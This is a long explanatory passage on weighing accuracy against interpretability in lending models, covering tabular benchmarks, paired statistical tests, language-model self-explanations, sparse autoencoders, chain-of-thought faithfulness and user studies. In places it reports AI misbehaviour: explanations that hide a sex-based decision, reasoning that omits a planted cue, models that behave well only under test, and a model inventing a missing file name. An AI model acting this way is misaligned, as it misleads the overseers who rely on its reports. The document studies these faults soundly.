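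*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) directly compares interpretable models with opaque ones and concludes that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reached a similar conclusion after comparing five additive models with six traditional ones. "No strict trade-off" means that an interpretable model can be highly accurate, though an accuracy gap may remain on some datasets. Three of the 2025 study's authors also helped to develop one of the additive models in Billa and colleagues' comparison, so independent evidence is especially useful.

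*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to explainable boosting. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality criteria. They ran sixteen kinds of model on these datasets and rated the results with Elo, a chess rating system in which a lead of *d* points implies an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), or about 91% for a 400-point lead. When they tuned each model and combined versions of it with different settings, two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two boosted-tree methods (LightGBM and CatBoost) took the first four places, ahead of explainable boosting.

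Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so a model that is better by 0.001 on every dataset gets the same rating as one that is better by 0.1. The ratings therefore show that the best opaque models predict better more often than not, but a lender can't tell from them whether the difference would matter. TabArena also averages eight versions of most models to reach peak performance, whereas a lender that wants a readable scorecard would deploy only one.

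TabArena's ratings count against Rudin's statement that complex neural networks have made no dent in noisy problems, if its datasets are as noisy as those she has in mind. On small datasets, the leading entry was a foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables that predicts outcomes for a new one without further training. By May 2026 the benchmark included seven such models, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). Comparisons from a few years ago may therefore understate how accurate the best opaque models are.

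| Kind of data | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Tabular, numerical outcome, curved relationships | Linear models fall behind; additive models and symbolic regression cope well |
| Tabular, numerical outcome, one input closely tied to it | Interpretable methods perform similarly |
| Tabular, yes-or-no outcome | Most interpretable methods overlap, with a slight lead for explainable boosting |
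| Tabular, with well-tuned opaque competitors | Explainable boosting ranks below the best boosted trees and neural networks, by margins that the Elo ratings do not record |
| Very noisy maintenance records | Logistic regression matched complex methods in Rudin's project |
| Images and raw text | Complex neural networks dominate |

### From a benchmark gap to a decision

If a lender finds that an interpretable model is less accurate, the model's decisions won't necessarily be worse. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a trade-off between the values those properties stand for. Requiring interpretability restricts the search to a subset of models, and the best model in that subset can match but not beat the best model overall on the measure used in training. But that measure may not fully capture the quality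 of decisions, which is what people care about.

The accuracy score may measure the wrong outcome. For instance, a hospital cares about patients with severe needs, but its data may contain only an easier-to-record proxy. Similarly, correcting the asthma effect in the pneumonia model could lower its test score while making it safer to use.

People also act on the output, so their decisions can be more or less accurate than the model. Suppose an opaque model is right on 90% of cases and a scorecard on 89%. If loan officers catch one in ten of the opaque model's errors and two in ten of the scorecard's, and never overrule a correct output, their decisions are right in 91.0% of cases with the opaque model and 91.2% with the scorecard, even though the scorecard is less accurate on its own.

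Fazelpour's argument does not show that officers will catch more of the scorecard's errors. In the flat-pricing experiments, people who saw a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its errors. The argument is a reason to measure the accuracy of officers' decisions as well as the accuracy of the models, but it does not settle which model will lead to more accurate decisions.

### Comparing a series of models on one's own data

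A lender can't determine from benchmarks how much accuracy it would give up for interpretability, so it has to measure the loss itself. The following procedure combines advice from these studies with standard practice.

1. Before fitting anything, choose the outcome, the measure of error, the groups to check and the largest loss the team would accept. Set aside test cases that nobody uses until the end, preferably the most recent ones, because the model will face future applicants.
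2. Run several standard algorithms with default settings. If they score about the same, a simple model has a good chance.
3. Fit a series of models with progressively fewer restrictions: a scorecard, a logistic regression, a small tree, an additive model without pairwise terms, one with them, and a tree ensemble. With only a few thousand cases, add a tabular foundation model.
4. Give every model a comparable tuning effort. Erickson and colleagues tried a default and 200 random settings for most models and scored each setting by eight-fold cross-validation. They found that a single validation split underestimates all models and favours those that already combine several versions.
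5. Fix each model's cut-off without looking at the test cases. Then run every model on the same test cases and record which ones it gets right.
6. Convert the difference into money, harm or whatever else the decision affects.

The series also shows which property reduces accuracy most. If the scorecard is right on 88.0% of cases, the additive model on 88.7% and the ensemble on 88.8%, most of the apparent loss comes from keeping the model small enough to work through by hand. A team that needs only decomposability can avoid most of that loss.

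### A paired comparison

Suppose the lender tests the ensemble and the scorecard on the same 2,000 applicants.

| | Scorecard right | Scorecard wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble right** | 1,660 | 116 |
| **Ensemble wrong** | 100 | 124 |

Only the 216 cases on which one model is right and the other wrong contribute to the gap. It is (116 − 100)/2,000 = 0.8 percentage points in favour of the ensemble. With *b* = 116, *c* = 100 and *n* = 2,000, the standard error is

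√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √215.9/2,000 ≈ 0.73 points

and the 95% interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.73, or about −0.6 to 2.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the test does not show that the scorecard loses accuracy. It also includes 2, so the test doesn't rule out a loss of two points. If the lender had decided beforehand to accept no more than two, it could not yet approve the scorecard on this evidence. With the same gap and the same rate of disagreement, it would need about 2,900 cases to bring the upper limit down to two.

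Testing both models on the same applicants makes the comparison more precise. If the lender had tested them on two separate groups of 2,000 and got the same two accuracies, the interval would have run from about −1.2 to 2.8.

The lender can now calculate what the difference in accuracy costs. Suppose a missed default costs €4,000 and refusing someone who would have repaid costs €300. Only the ensemble was right in 116 cases, 40 of which were defaults, and only the scorecard was right in 100 cases, 36 of which were defaults. The scorecard therefore missed four more defaults and refused 12 more good applicants than the ensemble. Those errors cost €16,000 + €3,600 = €19,600 more, or €9.80 per application.

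The same kind of calculation gives a 95% interval for this cost that runs from a saving of about €25 per application to a loss of about €44. The interval is wide because the cost depends mainly on 76 expensive cases. Reporting only the €9.80 estimate would make the choice look much clearer than it is. The lender should weigh this cost against the ensemble's other costs, such as testing whether its explanations are faithful.

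### Errors that distort the price

Comparing a complex model with a badly tuned simple one exaggerates the accuracy lost to interpretability. Developers may spend weeks tuning an ensemble and then compare it with a logistic regression on default settings, or with a scorecard whose weights they rounded carelessly. The same mistake can distort comparisons between interpretable models. Billa and colleagues found that explainable boosting often outperformed the neural additive model, although the neural additive model's developers had reported the opposite on some datasets. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which prevented explainable boosting from using pairwise terms.

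Reusing the test cases exaggerates an ensemble's accuracy in a less visible way. If a developer tries thirty ensembles on them and reports the best, part of that ensemble's lead is luck. The developer should choose among the thirty by cross-validation and test only the winner.

A random split can also give misleading results if conditions change after launch. When Billa and colleagues made the test outcomes differ from the training outcomes, polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking for numerical outcomes, while regularised linear models (which penalise large weights) were less affected. An ensemble's accuracy advantage on last year's applicants may likewise shrink during a recession, so the lender should repeat the comparison on data from several periods.

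An average can hide a large gap in one group. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants have short credit histories, and the ensemble alone is right on 21 of them and the scorecard alone on 9. The gap for this group is 6 points, with an interval of about 0.7 to 11.3, compared with 0.2 points for the other 1,800 applicants. The overall gap of 0.8 points would conceal a substantial loss of accuracy for people who may already find it hard to borrow. A team that searches through dozens of groups will find some large gaps by chance, so it should choose the groups before it sees the results.

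## Choosing criteria for language models and agents

A lender that wants software to read accountants' letters or complaints learns little from comparing accuracies, because no scorecard or additive model can compete at reading free text. It will probably consider a large language model, a neural network with billions of weights that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It may also consider an agent, a language model that works through many steps using other software, for instance to open files or send messages. Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency lose much of their original meaning for such models, but a team can still test some part of each.

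### Predicting a model that nobody can recompute

A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 500 years to work out a single token. Since no one can simulate such a model by hand, simulatability can only be judged by whether people can predict how the model will behave on related inputs.

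In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use "counterfactual simulatability" to mean how well a model's explanation of one output lets someone predict its outputs on other inputs. They score an explanation on precision, the share of those predictions that are correct, and generality, which is higher when the explanation allows predictions about more varied inputs.

Suppose a language model screens loan applications and sends one to manual review. The applicant has been in her job for eight months. The model's explanation is that applicants with less than a year in their job go to review and the others pass. A loan officer uses this explanation to predict the model's output for five altered applications.

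| Altered application | Officer's prediction | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in the job | Pass | Pass |
| Eight months, higher income | Review | Review |
| Eight months, existing customer | Review | Pass |
| Eight months, different town | Review | Review |
| Length of job left blank | Cannot tell | Not counted |

The officer is right in three cases out of four, so the precision is 75%. However, an officer who had never seen the explanation and simply repeated the original output would have been right in two of the four. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the gain over predictions made without the explanation, as a share of the largest possible gain:

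(*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

Here *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. For the officer, the result is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 50%.

### Whether models' explanations of themselves help

In 2023, Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. In one example, GPT-4's answer was that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and its explanation was that most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4's answer was that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was factually sound but misleading about the model. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to produce explanations that people approve of may not make them more precise.

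Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. The cases in each pair differed in at most two facts. Five other language models made the predictions, and self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain.

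These averages hide bad failures. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures in its explanation. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The explanation concealed the effect of sex on the decision, which is the kind of fault a lender would most want to catch.

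Most of the measured benefit also doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced GPT-5's explanations with those of unrelated models that had given the same answers, the benefit fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% of the maximum. They take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a different test, training two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no such advantage. A team can therefore treat a self-explanation much like a well-informed outsider's guess.

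The evidence from people is weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Language models doing a similar task gained between 15 and 32 points on average, so a team that used them in place of people would probably have overestimated the benefit. The volunteers' confidence rose more than their accuracy did, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes a loan officer much more confident but hardly more accurate could be worse than no explanation.

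The form of the explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small models questions about encyclopedia passages. They then gave a larger model different kinds of explanation and had it predict the small models' answers to further questions.

| Explanation | Change in exact predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18 to +24 |
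| The most influential sentence in the passage | +10 to +17 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3 to +4 |
| The most influential word or words | −1 to +1 |

Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the other forms of explanation, but much of its advantage came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18. For the language-model judges in the earlier experiment with volunteers, reasoning before the answer was no better than justification after it. A lender should compare the forms on its own task before choosing one.

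All of these tests used short answers. For longer texts, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that the model's summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. A predictability requirement therefore has to specify something checkable in the output, such as "the summary mentions every missed payment in the file".

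Language models can also give different answers and explanations for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this undermines faithfulness tests that change the input and compare the outputs, since the output might have changed anyway. Running each version of the input many times and comparing how often a given behaviour occurs largely solves this problem.

### Features and circuits

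Decomposability requires parts that each have an understandable meaning. A single neuron in a language model usually doesn't have one, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, therefore look for better units. They call these units features, meaning patterns inside the network rather than its inputs.

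A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. At a given point in the network, the model's internal state for one token is a list of numbers **x**, perhaps several thousand long. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns **d**ᵢ and approximates each state as a sum of a few of them:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *aᵢ***d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant and *aᵢ* is the strength of pattern *i*. In a basic version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty *λ*Σ|*aᵢ*|, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts in which a pattern is strong and give it a label, such as "late payment".

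These labels are less reliable than the input names in a credit file. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several failures of the method, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Two teams could therefore divide the same model into different parts.

A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together produce one behaviour. To find one, researchers switch off parts of the network, often by fixing each at its average value, and keep the smallest set that still does the task. The circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task with everything else switched off, and necessary if the model fails with only the circuit switched off.

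### How much of a model these accounts cover

Researchers can measure coverage by replacing part of the model with their account of it and checking how much of the model's performance remains. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0, switching off one layer raises it to 4.0, and replacing the layer's state with the autoencoder's approximation gives 2.2. The approximation has preserved (4.0 − 2.2)/(4.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the layer's contribution. That doesn't mean anyone understands 90% of the layer, because the labels may be wrong and the missing 10% may include the rare behaviour the team is worried about.

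Circuit analysis covers one narrow task at a time. There is no complete list of a language model's behaviours, so nobody can calculate what share of them the known circuits explain.

A more practical measure is whether these tools help someone predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues built a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and finds its cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of it.

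Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second language model the original exchange and asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe the model's internal states in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour but almost never linked them. For one tool, the output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

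The test didn't cover circuit experiments that switch parts of the model off, because the predictor could read the internal states but not alter them. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. Still, a lender shouldn't pay for a list of features on the assumption that it will help staff predict the model's behavior.

### Models built to be easier to take apart

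Developers can train a network to have simpler parts instead of searching for parts in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest model, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error.

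One task was to close a quotation with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a clear example of what decomposability could offer for language models, because the researchers found the fault by understanding the parts.

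Making a model sparser at a fixed size reduced its capability. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They worked out only three circuits by hand, each of which took one researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work and finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, unlike those in ordinary models. It also concerns small research models that no lender would deploy.

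A second approach builds the model on named concepts. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues set three conditions: the model and the user must agree on what each concept means, the concepts alone must determine the output, and the model must combine them in ways simple enough for the user to follow. They report that language models built this way perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how models are designed. This claim is much stronger than Gao and colleagues', but it rests on the developers' own comparison with equivalent models, which doesn't establish that a concept-based model could replace the strongest commercial ones. A lender offered such a model should run the same checks as for a concept bottleneck.

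### What training can and cannot promise

As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The developer of a language model can document the data, training objective and settings, report the finished model's test results, and keep an exact copy of the weights. But it cannot promise that training had only one solution, that the result is the best available, or that next year's version will handle a given application as this year's does.

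A lender that rents a model over the internet can promise even less, because it doesn't hold the weights and the provider may withdraw the version the lender tested. The closest substitute for algorithmic transparency is a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes, plus a set of tests that the lender reruns before accepting a new version. Even a fixed version may give different outputs for the same input, so the lender should keep a copy of each output it uses.

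### The chain of thought as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to be better evidence than a justification written afterwards, because the model generates the answer with the reasoning already in its context. But the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced an answer by planting a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They run the model with and without the cue. If the answer changes but the chain of thought omits the cue, a reader would be misled about the reason. A lender could run the same test by adding a branch manager's remark that an applicant comes from a good family.

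Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used one set of cues that changed the answers of the model gpt-oss-120b to exam questions 35% of the time. They rewarded the model for reasoning that let a second model, acting as a monitor, predict its answer without the cue. They scored the monitor by

√(share of influenced answers it catches × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

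so a monitor that catches 40% and clears 90% scores 60%. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On general follow-up questions with no planted cue, however, the monitor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and the improvement didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. Larger models were no more faithful before this training. A developer's claim to have made reasoning faithful may therefore hold only for the kind of influence it trained on.

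Karvonen and colleagues also found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict, even with the chain of thought visible. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

The chain of thought is still worth reading for leads. If it mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, the lender has good reason to test whether the neighbourhood affects the output. The lender should run the test even without such a mention, because the omission shows very little.

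### Better decisions or fuller understanding

Researchers disagree about what interpretability research should aim for. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge interpretability by the decisions it improves. They call a finding actionable if it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose other than interpretability. They rate research on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action works. Their main argument is that practical use is also a stricter test of whether a finding is true. A neat circuit diagram may reflect the method that produced it, but if an intervention changes the model as the diagram predicts, that is evidence that the account is right. They also note that most methods need access to the model's weights, which the owners of the most powerful models usually withhold.

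One argument for seeking fuller understanding is that tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. For example, nobody set out to test long lists until the bracket circuit gave them a reason to. Barez and colleagues also warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that behaves well only while it appears to be under test. Karvonen and colleagues add that interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that experiments on the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Orgad and colleagues accept part of this argument. They regard exploratory work as essential to the field and doubt that testing a model only from the outside can rule out deception or hidden triggers.

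The disagreement matters to a laboratory planning years of research. A lender choosing a system this year has an easier decision, because no available method gives a full understanding of a large language model. The lender should ask which decisions each interpretability tool would help its staff make better, and whether an ordinary test would help as much for less money.

### Four ways to deploy, or not

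The most restrictive way to use a language model in lending is to let it only draft inputs for an interpretable model. The language model might read an accountant's letter, fill in "months in business: 14", and quote the sentence it relied on. A loan officer confirms the entry, and a scorecard calculates the risk. The scorecard stays simulatable and decomposable, and the lender can give the applicant exact reasons based on confirmed facts. How the language model got from the letter to the number remains opaque, but anyone can check the number against the letter.

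This works only if each field records a fact. A field such as "credibility of the business plan, from 1 to 10" would move the opaque judgement into the scorecard. The lender should also measure the errors that officers miss by having other staff read a random sample of letters without seeing the draft. If they find no errors in 300 letters, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors only about 5% of the time.

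If the lender needs text rather than fields, it can require sources that staff can check. A model that answers staff questions about lending policy would have to quote the passage behind each statement. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the policy, and the reader can judge whether it supports the statement. Neither check shows why the model chose that passage or what it left out. For an agent, the equivalent is a log of every file it opens and every message it sends. The software that runs the agent should write this log, because the agent's own account would be another self-explanation.

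Behavioural tests suit tasks where nobody can check every output. The lender changes one fact, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, runs both versions many times and compares the results. With 30 runs each, 26 reviews against 1 is clear evidence of an effect, while 16 against 14 could easily be chance. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full automated investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at $1 to $2. The tests can expose odd causes that a reader would miss. In one of the researchers' cases, a model invented a file name for another program to use because its instructions included the rule "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. The lender gets a measured rate for one version of the model on the kinds of input it tried, but no assurance about other inputs and no complete reason for an individual decision.

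The remaining choice is not to use a language model for that decision. This is safest when the model itself would approve or refuse people who have a right to faithful reasons. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a language model's explanation of its own decision may not describe that procedure. A US bank must still give specific reasons, even though the model risk guidance excludes generative AI. Without the language model, the lender can take all its reasons from a model that its staff can inspect, but it has to pay people to read the letters or decide without the information in them.

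## Testing the choice with the people who will use the system

A model can have the property a team asked for and still fail to serve the purpose the team had in mind. In the experiments on pricing flats, seeing the small model's weights helped people predict its output but sometimes made them worse at correcting its mistakes. A lender that adopts a scorecard to help loan officers catch wrong refusals therefore can't know whether it helps until it has tested the scorecard with them.

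### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation.

| Level | What happens | Cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task, such as loan officers deciding past applications | Specialists' time and a careful design | Whether the system improves the work it is meant for |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output or choosing the better of two explanations | Lower, with many more possible participants | General facts, such as which explanations people follow under time pressure |
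| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part; a formal measure, such as the number of items on a card, stands in for understanding | Lowest | That one model does better than another on that measure |

Experts doing a shortened version of their own task also count as application-grounded, which puts this level within reach of more teams.

A limit such as "at most six items" is a functionally grounded test. It is easy enough to run at every retraining, but it means little unless people have shown that they can use cards of that size. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures like this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model, but they also accept them for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical. They leave open which measures and simplified tasks predict success at which real tasks.

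### When a simplified task misleads

Predicting the model's output, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, is a popular simplified task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether this task leads to the same conclusions as a real decision. They showed online participants 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of each meal's nutrients, and it misjudged a quarter of the meals. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

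In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

| Task | Outcome | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
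|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's decision | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Make one's own decision | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

A team that ran only the prediction task would have missed the 15-point difference in how often people caught the AI's mistakes (*p* = 0.01). Even with the real task, going by people's preferences would have led the team to choose the ingredient lists, although people caught fewer mistakes with them.

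Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision but can ignore it when making their own. When the researchers had 11 other people talk through their decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking probably made them study the explanations more closely, so a team shouldn't ask people to think aloud in the sessions it measures.

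The researchers repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Still, the evidence is limited to crowd workers, meals and one pair of explanations, and only the prediction task revealed the true fat content. Prediction tasks can mislead a team, but these experiments can't show how often.

For some uses, people need to work out the system's output themselves. If nurses have to calculate risks during a computer failure, a test in which they total scorecards from patients' charts is application-grounded. The same test would be only a proxy if the ward wanted nurses to notice when the scorecard is wrong.

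### Simulated users trained on the task

Because experiments with people are slow, a team can usually test only a few designs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes narrowing the options first with a simulated user, a machine-learning model trained to do the user's task. The team turns the task into a question with a known answer and generates many examples of what a user would see, each paired with the right answer. It then trains the simulated user on some of the examples and measures its accuracy on the rest. Low accuracy suggests that the design doesn't show the information needed for the task.

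The researchers compared simulated users with people on two questions. One was whether a model's output would rise if a particular input increased. The other was whether the training data wrongly listed the average age for some high earners instead of their real age. Each percentage for people comes from 20 crowd workers, who practised on 15 examples and then answered 15 more.

| What the user saw | Rising output: simulated user | Rising output: people | Faulty data: simulated user | Faulty data: people |
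|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Scores from an additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the only useful explanation for the first question, while SHAP and the additive model's scores were the useful ones for the second. Tests with simulated users identified the right methods in both cases. With SHAP, a simulated user detected the fault 63% of the time from one case but almost always from 100, so the researchers gave people plots that combined many cases.

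However, the simulated users were far more accurate than people. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the simulated users' scores as forecasts of human performance or relying on small differences between them. A lender should use the method as they intend, to choose what to test with people. The lender can drop a display that leaves the simulated user guessing, unless its officers have relevant knowledge that the simulated user lacked. A high score shows only that the answer can be found on the screen, and a busy officer may still miss it.

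### Language models as simulators

A language model can stand in for the user in a simulatability test without special training. The team gives it examples of another model's outputs, with explanations, and asks it to predict that model's outputs for new cases. In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reported that language models used this way can score well while making little use of the explanations.

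The researchers used six collections of texts, such as film reviews and short biographies, and classifiers that sorted the texts into classes. They chose the test texts so that the classifier misclassified about half of them, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the true class would score 50%. On several collections, simulators scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both.

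Explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four simulators by only one to three percentage points, and the fourth usually did worse with them. When the researchers changed what the simulators saw, 77% to 90% of predictions stayed the same, depending on the pair of prompts. On one collection of film reviews, the simulators nearly always gave the true sentiment, even though their task was to reproduce the classifier's mistakes. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. The researchers conclude that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, but do not claim that the explanations had no influence.

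An earlier remedy replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator had to learn from the examples and explanations. To test it, the researchers added a worthless explanation that only named the class, for instance by linking "Class 0" with "surgeon". This explanation revealed nothing about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real explanation method because it helped the simulator decode the labels.

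They recommend several controls:

- Include many cases that the model gets wrong, and prefer new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve itself.
- Add a worthless explanation that gives away the labels, and distrust any ranking in which it does well.
- Use several simulators, favour the more capable ones and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough random selections of cases, and report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance.

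The simulators had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. A team can check this by running its simulator with and without the explanations. If the scores are nearly the same, the team can't use the test to rank the explanations.

### Designing a test with people

The target use case should determine which outcome to measure. If a lender wants its officers to catch the model's wrong outputs, it should measure the share of wrong outputs they correct. It should also measure the share of right outputs they overrule, since an officer who overruled everything would catch every error. Liao and colleagues point out that prediction tasks don't measure whether users can tell when a model is likely to be wrong, and suggest testing this directly.

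The test therefore needs cases where the model is wrong. The lender can use past loans that the model rated as safe but that ended in default, though a default may have been bad luck that no officer could have foreseen. Cases with a planted fault, such as a monthly income entered as an annual one, have a clearer right answer. The lender should include both kinds and report the results separately.

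The comparison group should see the model's prediction without an explanation. In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with its recommendation and 74% with explanations as well. Of the 28-point gain over no AI, 22 points came from the recommendation alone. The AI alone was right about 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better overall than the AI did. Adding a group that sees random explanations, as in the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, can show whether the effect depends on what the explanations say.

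To test whether officers benefit from seeing how a scorecard works, the lender needs to use the same model for everyone and show its points to only some officers. Choosing between the scorecard and an opaque model requires a different test. The two models make different mistakes, so the lender should compare the cost of officers' final decisions with each model on a representative sample of applications.

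### How many people to test

Suppose officers who see only the prediction catch 50% of wrong outputs, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. If each person judges one wrong output, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

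= 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 166

people, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two catch rates. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170, or 340 for both groups. Detecting a rise to only 60% would take about 385 people per group.

If each person judges several wrong outputs, the test needs fewer people, but not proportionally fewer, because a careful officer tends to be careful every time. With *m* wrong outputs per person and a correlation *ρ* between one person's answers, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For ten outputs and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 33 people instead of the 17 it would need if the answers were independent.

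*How can I choose an explainer?*, the earlier of the two fraud studies, based its sample size on the number of cases instead. It calculated that 300 purchases per explanation method would be enough to detect a 15-point difference, and gave each of three analysts 100 of them. Adding purchases makes the results for those three analysts more precise, but does little to help predict how a fourth would perform.

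### With only twenty specialists

A bank may have only twenty officers who handle the relevant loans. Comparing two groups of ten would detect only a very large effect. It is better for every officer to work both with and without explanations, so that the bank can compare each officer's results under the two conditions. Half the officers should start with explanations and half without. Each application should appear with an explanation for half of the officers and without one for the rest, and no officer should see the same application twice.

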